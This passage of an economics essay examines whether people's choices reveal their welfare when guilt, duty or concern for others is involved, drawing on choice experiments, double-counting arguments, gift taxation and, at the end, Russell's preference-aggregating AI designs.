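An analyst can also make the opposite error and classify a principled choice as a mistake. The risk is greatest when analysts use happiness to estimate what people would choose if they were well informed. Bernheim notes that people may misjudge how much they will dislike a long commute and so choose the wrong place to live. Economists could use commuters' reported well-being to infer where they would have lived if they had known. But a man might live two hours from his office because his ill father needs him nearby, and report low satisfaction with his life, as he expected to. An analyst who assumes that well-informed people choose whatever makes them happiest will conclude that he underestimated how much he would dislike the commute, and may recommend a policy that encourages people like him to move.

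An analyst could make the same error about Norma's choice of olive oil. If the analyst defines her welfare by her experiences, her vegan principles look like a bias that keeps her from butter. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that economists commonly assume people care only about standard goods, and attribute most behaviour that doesn't fit to framing. An analyst who assumes this can easily mistake a moral reason missing from the model for confusion.

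Tests of consistency can be misleading too. Economists sometimes measure the quality of people's decisions by counting violations of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Sen's polite boy violates it because he follows a rule against taking the largest apple, so an economist who ranks only the apples would count at least one of his choices as a mistake. Bernheim's definition gives a better answer. The boy understands which apples he can have, so his choices are not mistakes, even though they do not reveal which apple he would enjoy more.

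## Guilt, pride and the act of choosing

Mira sleeps well after missing a visit, but suppose instead that guilt would ruin the concert for her if she chose it over her aunt. The visit would then be the better choice for her. But if her aunt's doctor banned visitors that Friday, Mira could go to the concert with a clear conscience and enjoy it more than the visit. An analyst who knows only that she always chooses the visit would wrongly count the ban as a loss to her.

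Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky call this the non-comparability problem in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024). If choosing itself brings guilt, pride or anxiety, an outcome a person picks and the same outcome assigned by someone else are different goods. A person's choices compare outcomes she picks, but a government often wants to know about outcomes it would assign. Removing mistakes from the choices doesn't help, because Mira makes no mistake by staying away from a concert where she would feel guilty.

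### What Norma's choices leave out

The main example in *Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) is Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally, because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish, and fervently wishes that someone else would make the decision and give her all the money. She shares only because she would otherwise feel guilty, and she would be happier without the option.

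Kőszegi and Rabin write down preferences of this kind. Let f measure how much a person likes a split for its own sake, and let g measure how fair she thinks it is. Her welfare is

*f(the split she picks) − θ × (how far its g falls short of the fairest split she could have picked),*

where θ is the strength of her guilt. If θ is large enough, she always picks the fairest split available, so g alone determines what she does. But she then has no shortfall to feel guilty about, so f alone determines how well off she is.

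Suppose Norma has $10 to divide and f is simply the number of dollars she gets. An equal split gives her 5. If she keeps everything, she gets 10 but loses, say, 8 to guilt. If someone else hands her everything, no fairer split was open to her, so she gets the full 10. Now compare her with Nora, who loves having the chance to be generous and so gains an extra 10 whenever the decision is hers:

| Situation | Norma's welfare | Nora's welfare |
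|---|---|---|
| She decides, and splits equally | 5 | 15 |
| She decides, and keeps everything | 2 | 12 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 10 | 10 |

Norma and Nora both split money equally whenever they can, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them divide it. Yet Norma is best off when someone else gives her all the money, while Nora is worst off when that happens to her.

The general proof takes only a few lines. Let X be the menu of options open to a person, x the option she picks, and U(X, x) her welfare. If she picks x\* from X, then

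*U(X, x\*) ≥ U(X, x) for every x in X.*

Now add an amount W(X), which may depend on the menu but not on what she picks from it. Both sides of the inequality rise by the same amount:

*U(X, x\*) + W(X) ≥ U(X, x) + W(X) for every x in X.*

So U + W explains all her choices as well as U does. But adding W changes the difference in welfare between two menus X and Y by W(X) − W(Y), which can be any number. We therefore cannot tell from her choices which menu is better for her. In the table, W is 10 when the woman decides and 0 when she doesn't.

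Kőszegi and Rabin prove that this holds even with unlimited data on a perfectly rational person. Whatever she chooses, her behaviour is consistent with any menu being the best one for her. In their most extreme example, a person always picks cake over a painful early death, yet her choices are consistent with her being better off if death were her only option. We can safely rule that out, but we do so by common sense. Economists usually assume that an outcome is equally good for a person whatever else was on the menu. Kőszegi and Rabin think this assumption is often reasonable, and mainly want economists to admit that they are making it.

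Choices may be a less reliable guide to welfare when people divide money with others. In experiments, most people would rather have $11 and let a stranger have $25 than have $10 each. Coming out behind may still bother them. Many might be happier if someone simply assigned $10 to each, and might choose the unequal split only because they would feel even worse about costing a stranger $15.

### Paying to avoid a request

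An obvious remedy is to let people choose whether to face the choice. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, used a dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, divides $10 with a receiver who has no say. According to *Giving in dictator games*, a later article on similar experiments, the dictators first made their division and then learned they could leave with $9 instead. If they left, the receiver got nothing and never found out there had been money to divide. Over two studies, about a third of the dictators left.

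A dictator who wanted as much money as possible could have stayed and kept all $10, and one who was content with $9 could have stayed and given the receiver the other dollar. Leaving with $9 makes sense only for someone who cares about something besides the two payments, such as what the receiver thinks of him or whether he has to refuse someone.

Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber studied exits of this kind in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012) and concluded that people often share to avoid looking selfish. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Malmendier studied the question in door-to-door fundraising. People who knew a fundraiser was coming could choose not to answer the door, unlike those who had no notice. The researchers used people's decisions to avoid the fundraiser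 to estimate how much they disliked being solicited.

An economist can infer welfare from avoidance by finding the most a person would pay to escape a request. If she would pay at most $4, he concludes that the request makes her $4 worse off, even if she smiles and gives $10 when a fundraiser knocks on her door. Someone who inferred her welfare from the donation alone would think that she was glad of the chance to give.

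Saruya and Yagasaki (2025) formalize the same reasoning in *Norms and Emotions*. In their model, a person first chooses a menu in private and then chooses from it in public. If she strictly prefers a menu whose only option is giving nothing to a menu that also lets her give $10, they infer that having to choose in public makes her worse off. This inference depends on their assumption that she feels no pride or shame when choosing the menu, because nobody is watching.

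### Why escaping has a cost of its own

Norma is a counterexample. Suppose we offer to pass her decision to a third party who is certain to give her all $10. If she accepts, her friend will get nothing because of what she did, so she feels just as responsible as if she had kept the money herself. She turns the offer down and splits the money equally. An economist who values the opportunity to share by what she gives up for it will conclude that it is worth more than $10 to her. But according to the table, she gets 5 with the opportunity and would have had 10 without it.

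Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for replying that most people aren't like Norma and that guilt belongs mainly to the final act of giving or refusing. Someone dining out may choose a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish, and picking the restaurant can stir up feelings just as picking the dish can. They also prove that, however many stages an economist observes, he still has to assume that the first menu has no effect of its own on welfare. He cannot test this with data on those choices, because a welfare effect that depends only on the first menu never affects what anyone picks from it.

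They leave open the possibility that feelings may fade when a decision is remote enough from its outcome, in which case a well-designed early choice could reveal welfare. But an economist would have to find out why the feelings faded. If people had only lost track of where a long series of decisions was leading, their early choices would not show what was good for them.

In 2025 Bernheim and colleagues surveyed 496 people about the doorstep case, asking them to imagine someone collecting for a children's hospital. In one version, respondents knew who was at the door and could decide not to open it. In another, they were out and saw the visitor later on a doorbell camera. Respondents with generous inclinations reported more guilt when they chose not to open the door than when they were out, a difference of more than 30 percent of the scale's full range. They also reported less pride and less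 happiness. These feelings were imagined, but they are what one would expect if hiding from a fundraiser is worse than missing one. If it is worse, the amount someone will pay to hide is a poor measure of what she would gain if nobody came.

### An experiment with seven feelings

Bernheim and colleagues propose a different method, which combines people's choices with reports of how they feel:

1. Ask people how each option in a choice makes them feel, or would make them feel.
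2. Use their choices to estimate how much weight they give to each feeling.
3. Ask them how they feel when someone else decides, and apply the same weights.

We need choices to determine the weights because, with a single question about happiness, the weighting depends on what the word means. Someone who is well fed but tired may give one number when asked how happy he is and another when asked how satisfied he is, and we can't learn from either number how much he would give up to be less tired.

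They tried the method on people recruited online in 2021, with 2,365 participants in the main estimates. Each participant faced several ways of dividing a few dollars with a randomly chosen partner, and chance determined which one they received. There were three kinds of task:

- *Computer-assigned splits.* A computer picked the split, and the partner learned that the participant wasn't responsible for it. Each participant saw eight of these.
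- *Dictator games.* The participant chose between a fairer split and a more selfish one, and the partner learned both what the options were and which one the participant had picked. There were seven games.
- *Opt-out games.* About half of the participants could either play one of the dictator games or leave with a fixed payment of $5, $4, $3.50 or $3. If they left, the partner got nothing and heard nothing about it.

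In the first dictator game, participants chose between $2 for themselves with $0.50 for their partner, and $4 for themselves with nothing for their partner. Only 32 percent chose the fairer split. Over the next three games, the partner's share of the fairer split rose to $2. Over the last three, the participant's payoff from the selfish option fell to $2.50. In the final game, 83 percent chose the fairer split of $2 each.

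Well over half of participants left when leaving paid at least as much as the selfish split, and many left even when it paid less. Those who had chosen the fairer split in the matching dictator game almost always left or shared rather than staying to take the money. Leaving does nothing for the partner, so the sharers who left cannot have been determined that the partner get a share. They may still have had a principle about how to act once someone is relying on them, since a person can think she must answer a request fairly without thinking she must put herself in a position to be asked.

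After each decision, participants rated seven feelings from 1 to 5. Two were broad, happiness and overall satisfaction. The other five were guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, a sense that the outcome was fair, and a sense that it was unfair. Participants rated how they felt at the time and how they expected to feel later. They also rated the option they had turned down.

The statistical model gives each option a score, v, which is the sum of its ratings multiplied by their weights. The probability that someone chooses option j is

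*P(j) = e^v(j) ÷ (the sum of e^v over all the available options).*

With the other feelings held fixed, moving overall satisfaction from its lowest rating to its highest raised the chance of choosing an option by 39 percentage points on average. The same change in happiness raised it by 31 points, and in financial satisfaction by 28. Guilt lowered the chance by 13 points and a sense of unfairness by 10. Pride and a sense of fairness made almost no difference after controlling for the other feelings. If people simply maximized happiness or satisfaction, guilt should not have affected their choices when both were held fixed, so Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither measures welfare adequately.

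People might have adjusted their ratings to justify the choices they had just made. To check this, Bernheim and colleagues asked a separate group of about 200 people to rate their feelings before choosing, and the results were much the same. Weights estimated from the opt-out games also predicted choices in the dictator games well, which suggests that people weigh these feelings similarly in both kinds of game.

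### What the splits were worth

The next step converts the scores into dollars. An outcome is worth $3 on this scale if it is as good for the participant as receiving $3 from the computer when the partner gets nothing and no alternative is mentioned.

Choosing to take $4 and leave the partner with nothing was worth only $2.68 on average in the first game and $2.31 in the fourth, where the partner missed out on $2 instead of $0.50. Choosing an even split of $2 each was worth $4.34 in the fourth game, more than both payments combined, and $4.76 in the seventh, where participants gave up only $0.50 to be fair. These averages include people who picked the other option and reported how they would have felt.

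People were better off when the computer made the same choice for them. Among the options people actually chose, a selfish split was worth $1.03 more if the computer assigned it, and a fairer split was worth $0.37 more. The fairer split was worth less when chosen, despite any pride in choosing it, apparently because choosing made people aware of what they were giving up. Telling people the alternative lowered the value of a computer-assigned fairer split by $0.38, to about the same as a chosen one. Even when people were told the alternative, a selfish split was worth $0.76 more if the computer assigned it, so the act of choosing it made them worse off.

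Bernheim and colleagues compared both options for every participant and found that the advantage of the fairer split over the selfish one was $0.80 larger when participants chose than when the computer did. A government that relied on people's choices would therefore overestimate how much they gain when it imposes a fairer split. It would also overestimate the number who gain at all, by 7 to just over 15 percent, depending on the game.

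The average participant was still unlike Norma. By definition, receiving $4 from the computer with nothing for the partner is worth $4. An even split was worth at least $4.34 to people who chose it, and even more when the computer assigned it. Most of the apparent taste for fairness therefore remains after the correction, although some people who would choose the fairer split are better off if someone else imposes the selfish one.

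Bernheim and colleagues also compared two ways of valuing the chance to play a dictator game. They inferred one value from how much money it took to get people to leave, and based the other on the feelings people reported when they had to play.

| The choice in the game (participant/partner) | Value inferred from opting out | Value based on feelings |
|---|---|---|
| $2/$1.50 or $4/$0 | $3.82 | $3.88 |
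| $2/$2 or $4/$0 | $4.11 | $5.01 |
| $2/$2 or $3.50/$0 | $3.87 | $4.77 |

The two methods agree in the first row, but the opt-out method understates the game's value by about 90 cents in the others. Two errors push its estimate in opposite directions. Leaving felt worse than getting the same payment from the computer, so people were reluctant to leave, which makes the game look better than it is. But being able to leave also made the game worse for those who stayed. Choosing the fairer split was worth $0.42 less on average when they could have left with a payment instead. The opt-out method is accurate in the first row only because these errors happened to cancel out. It undervalues the chance to share for these participants but overvalues it for Norma, so an economist can't correct it by always adjusting in the same direction.

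The same problem arises when people make decisions about their own retirement savings. In another of the 2025 surveys, respondents considered a higher penalty for early withdrawals, as a way to help them save. 44 percent thought the penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19 percent thought so if the government imposed it. Respondents expected to be much angrier about the imposed penalty, so part of the difference may come from resentment of the government rather than satisfaction in choosing. Either way, the number of people who would sign up for such a penalty is a bad estimate of the number who would benefit from a law imposing it.

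### What the method would record for Mira

The method depends on a strong assumption, which Bernheim and colleagues state openly. They suppose that people ultimately want only mental states of their own, and want anything else only because of how it will make them feel. This does not make people selfish, because their feelings may depend on what happens to others. Norma's guilt fits the assumption, and so does Sen's sympathy, in which someone else's suffering makes a person feel worse. Commitment does not fit, because someone who acts from commitment may knowingly choose the option that feels worse.

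The assumption also conflicts with Bernheim and Taubinsky's 2018 view that Norman can benefit from help for flood victims even if he never hears about it. Under the newer method, a policy that changes none of Norman's feelings cannot affect his welfare. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that this is contentious and mention the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give people any experiences they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want more than experiences.

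They need the assumption to block the proof about Norma, which works because W(X) can take any value without affecting her choices. If only feelings matter, and participants report all the relevant ones, two situations that feel the same must be equally good, so there can be no unobserved W. But if people also act on principle, the estimated weights on feelings may be wrong. Suppose a hundred people like Mira each give up a concert for a visit, and each reports feeling slightly prouder at the bedside and much happier at the concert. A model that includes only feelings can explain their visits by giving pride an enormous weight. It would then apply that weight everywhere, even though none of them visited in order to feel proud.

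We can also apply the weights from the experiment to Mira herself. They come from decisions about a few dollars, so this is only an illustration. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weights in the score are 2.05 for happiness, 2.60 for overall satisfaction, −0.85 for guilt and 0.08 for pride. Suppose Mira rates her happiness 0.5 higher at the concert, her guilt 0.25 higher and her pride 0.25 lower, and the two evenings are equal in money and fairness. If she also rates her satisfaction 0.25 higher at the concert, its score exceeds the visit's by

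*2.05 × 0.5 + 2.60 × 0.25 − 0.85 × 0.25 − 0.08 × 0.25 ≈ 1.44.*

The model then records the concert as better for her and gives her an 81 percent chance of choosing it. It treats her actual visit as a random departure from what she wanted.

But "overall satisfaction" is ambiguous. Mira might take the question to be about whether she is satisfied with what she did, and rate the visit 0.75 higher because she thinks it was right. The difference in scores becomes −1.16, and the model now predicts a 76 percent chance that she visits and counts the visit as better for her, although the evenings are the same and only her understanding of one question has changed. The ambiguity matters more because satisfaction has the largest weight of the seven.

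Bernheim and colleagues test for motives that their seven ratings miss. If people chose the fairer split partly on principle, they should favour it even when both options feel the same. Instead, they slightly disfavoured it. The estimated constant was −0.29, which means that about 43 percent would choose the fairer split if all the ratings were equal. This is evidence against a widespread commitment to sharing in these games, but it isn't conclusive. A participant's sense of fairness, like her satisfaction, may already include a moral judgement, and an average can hide a minority who act on principle. Mira's case also differs from these games, because she has a firm principle about her aunt, and few people have one about splitting $4 with a stranger online.

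Mira's case also differs from Norma's. Norma wants her friend's money and is relieved if someone else takes the decision away. Mira wants her aunt to have company, so a ban on visitors would disappoint her for her aunt's sake, even though it would free her to enjoy the concert. Since she feels little guilt, she would enjoy the concert about as much if she chose it as if the doctor's ban left her free to go. The non-comparability problem therefore hardly affects her, and her choice is misleading only because she made it from duty.

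If Mira keeps how she felt separate from what she approves of, an analyst could learn from her reports of her feelings that the concert was the more enjoyable evening, which he could not learn from her choice. He could then use her reports without taking the weights from choices like hers, but he would need another way to decide how much an hour of music is worth against a little guilt.

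## Whether concern for others should count when welfare is added up

A government that weighs one person's gain against another's loss can add up people's welfare or how far they get what they want. The totals differ when people care about one another. If Mira's visit comforts her aunt, the comfort is good for the aunt, and Mira wants it too, so an analyst who adds up preferences counts it twice, once for each of them.

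### How being loved adds weight

Let w_A and w_B be the welfare of two people, A and B. Suppose that A's preferences give B's welfare a weight of a, and that B's preferences give A's welfare a weight of b:

*U_A = w_A + a × w_B*

*U_B = w_B + b × w_A*

Adding the two gives

*U_A + U_B = (1 + b) × w_A + (1 + a) × w_B.*

Each unit of B's welfare now counts 1 + a times, solely because A cares about B. Economists call this double counting.

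Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine, which would give 10 units of welfare to Beth or 12 to Carl. One other person loves Beth and gives her welfare half the weight of their own, while nobody loves Carl. An analyst who adds up preferences would count 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 units for Beth and 12 for Carl. The analyst would give Beth the dose because someone loves her, even though Carl would benefit more from it.

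Double counting can also harm the person who cares. Suppose A's preferences give B's welfare half the weight of her own, B is selfish, and a policy lowers A's welfare by 4 units and raises B's by 3. A's utility changes by −4 + 0.5 × 3 = −2.5 and B's by +3, so summed utility rises by 0.5, although summed welfare falls by 1 and A would refuse the policy. A would accept a loss only if B gained more than twice as much, but summed utility rises whenever B gains more than two-thirds of what A loses. This second threshold falls as A cares more about B, which makes it easier for an analyst to justify taking from her.

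The extra weight grows if people care about each other's preferences as well as each other's welfare. Suppose A and B each give a weight of 0.5 to the other's whole utility. One more unit of welfare for A then raises A's utility by 4/3 and B's by 2/3, because A is also pleased that B is pleased. The unit adds 2 to total utility, instead of the 1.5 it would add if each gave the same weight only to the other's welfare.

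### Arguments for leaving concern out

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person herself will have or do, from external preferences, about what others will have or do. In one of his examples, a town can build a swimming pool or a theatre. 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 who do neither favour the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin objected that each swimmer benefits from his admirers' preferences as well as his own, so people's chances of getting what they want depend on how much others like them.

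The economist John Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude only hostile preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He proposed this in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (in Sen and Williams's 1982 collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*). He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. In 1988 he argued for excluding all external preferences, including kind ones, because counting them gives more weight to people with many well-wishers.

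The formula represents malice as a negative weight on another person's welfare. If three people each give Carl's welfare a weight of −0.5, each unit of his welfare counts for 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so hurting him raises the total. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against this kind of objection by arguing that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that the hatred need not be intense if enough people feel it. With a weight of −0.01, hurting Carl raises the total once 101 people give his welfare that weight.

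Chang also repeats Sen's comparison of two societies. In one, the government gives a poor person some of a rich person's wealth. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich person. The poor person's gain in utility is the same in both societies, and so is the rich person's loss. Anyone who judges societies only by how much utility each person has must rank the two as equally good. An alternative is to remove some preferences before adding up the rest, which the political theorist Robert Goodin called "laundering preferences". He argued that if we count people's preferences out of respect for people, we have no reason to count a wish to degrade someone.

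These are strong arguments against counting malice, which is a real motive. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments in which people make others worse off even when they lose by it themselves. But the arguments do not show that kindness should be excluded too. The economist Ng argues that it should be, at least where concern for others makes a person's preferences diverge from her own welfare. On this view, an analyst should then ignore both altruism and malice and add up welfare alone.

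Ng's restriction matters because some concern for others affects the welfare of the person who has it. Suppose Beth's friend would grieve if she went untreated, and his grief would lower his welfare by 5 units. Treating Beth then produces 15 units of welfare, 10 for her and 5 for him, and an analyst who records 15 has not double-counted. If the friend thinks Beth should have the medicine but would feel no worse if Carl got it, treating her produces only 10. Sen would call the friend's concern sympathy in the first case and commitment in the second, where recording a benefit for him would count Beth's gain twice.

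But Carl still loses the medicine when the friend's grief is real. Someone who objects that Carl's treatment should not depend on his popularity will object here too, even though welfare has now been added up correctly. That objection is about fairness between patients, and a hospital could accept it by ignoring friends' grief, even though grief is bad for the friends.

### Arguments for counting it

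Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, denied that Dworkin's swimmers benefit from double counting. He argued that the 20 admirers have one vote each, like everyone else, and chose to use it for the swimmers. If the town ignores their votes, it treats them as if they did not exist. Hart is right about votes, but the medicine case concerns amounts of benefit, and the 20 admirers do not benefit from a pool merely because they voted for it.

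A more serious objection is that excluding concern for others ignores what people care about most. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi writes that parents who make great sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness and only secondarily for their own. He thinks our interests extend far beyond our own experiences. If he is right, an analyst who excludes a mother's concern for her son leaves out the standard by which she would judge her own life.

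It is also unclear where a parent's own good ends. A son's recovery is good for him, but his mother might also call it the best thing that happened to her that year. An analyst who wants to leave out her concern for him has to decide how much of that benefit is her own. Philosophers who count only desires about a person's own life toward that person's welfare face the same difficulty.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who study law and economics, treat a taste for fairness like any other taste, such as a taste for wine. If people are happier under rules they think fair, that happiness counts. But Kaplow and Shavell think fairness should have no weight beyond this. As Chang explains, they argue that a theory that gives weight to anything besides people's utilities must sometimes deny that a change is an improvement even though everyone prefers it, which violates the *Pareto principle*.

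Excluding concern for others does not always have this result. In the transfer case, U_A = w_A + 0.5 × w_B and U_B = w_B, so

*U_A + 0.5 × U_B = w_A + w_B.*

Summed welfare is A's utility plus half of B's. It therefore rises whenever both of them prefer a change.

When several people care about the same person, an analyst who adds up welfare without counting that concern can reject a programme that everyone affected wants. Suppose two parents each weight their child's welfare at 0.8 of their own, and the child cares only about himself. A programme would lower each parent's welfare by 7 units and raise the child's by 10. Each parent's utility, which includes concern for the child, would change by −7 + 8 = +1 and the child's by +10, so all three want the programme. But summed welfare would change by −7 − 7 + 10 = −4, so the analyst would reject it.

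He could reply that the family may go ahead, because the parents are entitled to give up some of their own welfare for their child, and that he claims only that the total falls. Chang proposes a rule with a similar effect. A theory of fairness can include the Pareto principle and give it priority, so that its other principles apply only when people's preferences conflict. A government following this rule would give the family its programme but would not let the concern of Beth's friend decide the outcome against Carl. Chang's rule answers the claim that fairness must sometimes make everyone worse off, but it does not settle which concerns to exclude when people disagree.

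### Alice and Bob's rent

Economists have found another reason to leave concern for others out of many calculations, one that does not depend on any view about fairness. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, explains it with Alice and Bob, who live together but keep separate budgets. They can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. It has a study worth $100 a month to Alice and a lounge worth $100 a month to Bob. Because each wants the other to be happy, each would also pay $50 a month for the other to have their room.

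An analyst asks Alice and Bob what each would pay for the larger flat, and each says $150. He reports benefits of $300 and recommends the move, since the extra rent is $250. They split the extra rent, so Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, and Bob also pays more for his lounge than it is worth to him. Because they are fond of each other, each is also sorry about the other's loss. Each $150 answer included pleasure in the other's room but left out regret at the other's rent.

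The result depends on what Alice cares about, as her gain or loss from the move shows:

| What Alice cares about besides her own gain | Her monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 − 125 = −$25 |
| Bob's welfare, at half the weight of her own | −25 + 0.5 × (−25) = −$37.50 |
| Only whether Bob has a lounge, which is worth $50 to her | 100 + 50 − 125 = +$25 |

In the second row, Alice wants Bob to be well off by his own standards, which Bergstrom calls pure altruism. Her concern makes a bad deal worse but never turns it into a good one. If the extra rent were $150, the same concern would make a good deal better. The analyst can get the right answer by asking each of them how much they would pay for the benefits they would receive themselves, which gives $200 and a recommendation to stay put.

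The same reasoning applies to a whole society that is deciding whether to provide slightly more of some shared good, such as street lighting. Suppose money is already distributed efficiently, so that nobody could move a dollar from one person to another in a way that everyone would welcome. We can then weight people's utilities so that an extra dollar adds the same amount, k, to the weighted total whoever receives it. That amount includes the pleasure other people take in the recipient's good fortune. If person j would give up m_j dollars for the extra lighting on purely private grounds, the lighting adds as much to the total as giving her m_j dollars would, which is k × m_j. Paying for the lighting takes away k × cost. The extra lighting raises the total if

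*k × (the sum of everyone's m_j) > k × cost,*

and k cancels. Concern for others affects how much a dollar in each person's hands is worth, but it affects the benefit and the cost in the same proportion, so only the private values remain.

The condition about the distribution of money explains the parents' programme. If the units are dollars, the parents could give their child the $14 that the programme would cost them, and he would have $14 instead of $10. The programme appeals to all three only because the parents have not yet given him enough. Bergstrom notes that, in such cases, everyone could prefer a package that includes even a small, entirely wasteful project, if it also included the right transfers. He also shows that the private test can be too strict for large changes, even when money is distributed efficiently. Everyone might support a project that fails the test, because some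 people would accept a private loss for the sake of others.

The environmental economist Michael Hanemann objected that a value people hold out of altruism is as legitimate as any other. That is true, but it is consistent with Bergstrom's result, which treats Alice's concern for Bob as fully legitimate and applies it to his rent as well as to his lounge. The result also doesn't determine who should get the medicine. A single dose cannot be shared, and Beth and Carl cannot settle it by paying each other, so the hospital has to compare their welfare directly.

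### Caring only about someone's safety

In the last row of the table, Alice wants Bob to have a lounge but does not mind what he pays for it. Many people may have a similar attitude to other people's safety. A man may want his neighbour to have a smoke alarm even if she would rather spend the money on food. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, shows that, in a utilitarian calculation, what people would pay for others' safety should count in full if and only if they care about nothing else in those people's lives. The man then benefits from his neighbour's safety, and her bill causes him no offsetting loss. Bergstrom reports that for mixtures of this attitude with pure altruism, the right figure lies somewhere between the private value and the full one.

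A good deal of money depends on which attitude people have. Governments value safety measures by what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Anne Forrest asked people in Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce one hazard. According to Bergstrom, they would on average pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much for the whole country.

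*The Value of Human Life* argues that government agencies are wrong to ignore people's concern for others when that concern is only about safety. *Altruism and the Statistical Value of Human Life for Policy and Regulation* estimates the kind of adjustment that Jones-Lee (1992) proposed in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, and concludes that the usual values of a statistical life are too low by a factor of two to three. If people were pure altruists, no adjustment would be needed.

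A survey can help to tell the two attitudes apart by specifying what other people would pay. In Per-Olov Johansson's version, respondents say what they would pay for a project, assuming everyone else is taxed exactly as much as the project is worth to them. A pure altruist then has no reason to add anything for other people, since they gain nothing on balance, but someone who cares only about other people's safety still does. The same ambiguity affects surveys that ask people to put a price on nature, where the private benefit is harder to identify.

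But an efficient policy may depend on a concern that its beneficiaries would resent. The neighbour would rather have the food than the smoke alarm, and her preferences already take account of her safety. An analyst who adds the man's $50 to her own valuation may recommend an alarm that she has to help pay for and does not think is worth the money. The calculation correctly adds up preferences, but as a measure of welfare it is only as good as the man's judgement of what is best for her.

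### Taxing gifts and bequests

Tax economists have the same dispute over whether a government deciding how to tax gifts should count a mother's $1,000 gift to her son as a benefit to him alone or to both of them.

Kaplow (2010), in *On the Taxation of Private Transfers*, argues that when a mother gives money to her son, both her satisfaction and his gain should count. She could have spent the money on herself, so she must have valued giving it more, and the son has also gained. Kaplow rejects the charge of double counting because it would imply either that the mother's satisfaction from giving is not part of her welfare, although her satisfaction from eating pizza would be, or that the son is not a member of society. Since the mother considers only her own benefit from giving, which may include her concern for him, she gives too little from society's point of view. Kaplow sees this as a reason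 to subsidize gifts, though other effects may outweigh it, such as lower tax revenue if people who receive gifts work less.

Diamond (2006), in *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods*, considers donations to things that everyone shares. Suppose a government stops paying for a hospital wing, and donors pay for an identical one. The wing and its cost are the same as before, but the donors now enjoy what economists call a warm glow. If the glow counts, welfare has risen. Diamond accepts that there is a clear argument for counting it, which is that people's preferences include it and explain what they do. He gives several reasons for doubt:

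- People may also get a warm glow from campaigning for the government to build the wing. An analyst who counts the donors' glow and forgets the campaigners' will favour private funding for no good reason.
- The glow depends on the circumstances. Donors might lose it if they realized that the government had left the wing unbuilt so that they could enjoy paying for it.
- Part of the glow may be relief from social pressure to give, in which case the government could do as much good by reducing the pressure.
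- A measure of social welfare already expresses concern for the patients by including their welfare. Diamond credits the economist Peter Hammond with the argument that adding other people's concern for them is double counting.

Diamond concludes that giving people warm glows does not seem a good use of resources. Only his last reason is a matter of principle, and Kaplow's reply to it is convincing where the glow is a real feeling. The others are good reasons to doubt that anyone can measure the glow well enough to base a tax on it.

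Kaplow's argument is weaker for people who give from duty. He infers from the mother's choice to give that she benefits, but Boadway and Cuff (2015) point out in *Tax treatment of bequests when donor benefits are discounted* that some people leave bequests out of obligation and are worse off for it. Suppose the mother would get 10 units of welfare from spending the money on herself, and her son would get 9 if she gave it to him. If giving would please her by 9.5 units, she keeps the money, although the gift would have produced 18.5 units in total. A small subsidy could then do a lot of good. If giving would not please her at all but a subsidy would make her feel obliged to give, the subsidy would replace her 10 units with his 9. If the son were much poorer and would gain 15 units, the case for the subsidy would rest on his need and not on any benefit to her.

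Boadway and Cuff also report an argument by the economist James Mirrlees. When someone saves for her old age, we count what she will enjoy when she is old, and we do not add a further benefit now for her concern about her future self. Mirrlees argues that saving for an heir should be treated the same way. One reply is that if she looks forward to her retirement with pleasure, that pleasure is part of her welfare today, but if she saves only because it is prudent, there is nothing to add. The same distinction applies to saving for an heir.

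If a government ignores the benefit donors get from giving, a mother who leaves a bequest appears worse off than one who earns the same income but leaves nothing, because she consumes less. Boadway and Cuff therefore consider giving donors a tax credit to compensate for their lower consumption. They let the government give the donor's benefit any weight from zero (ignoring it) to one (counting it in full). A weight in between would make sense if some donors give gladly and others from duty, and the government cannot tell them apart.

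### Machines that serve more than one person

Designers of AI systems face the problem when a machine acts for several people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an early statement of it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which he proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those are. For two people, he writes each person's preferences as their own welfare plus a "care" coefficient multiplied by the other's welfare, as in the formula for A and B, and has the machine maximize the sum. Such a machine would give the medicine to Beth and would take 4 units from A to give B 3.

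Russell follows Harsanyi on malice and suggests that designers could have a machine disregard negative coefficients. He finds envy and pride harder to deal with, because much of what people want is to do better than others. Suppose A gives B's welfare a weight of a, but also loses e for every unit by which B is ahead of her and gains e for every unit by which she is ahead of B. Her utility is

*w_A + a × w_B − e × (w_B − w_A) = (1 + e) × w_A + (a − e) × w_B.*

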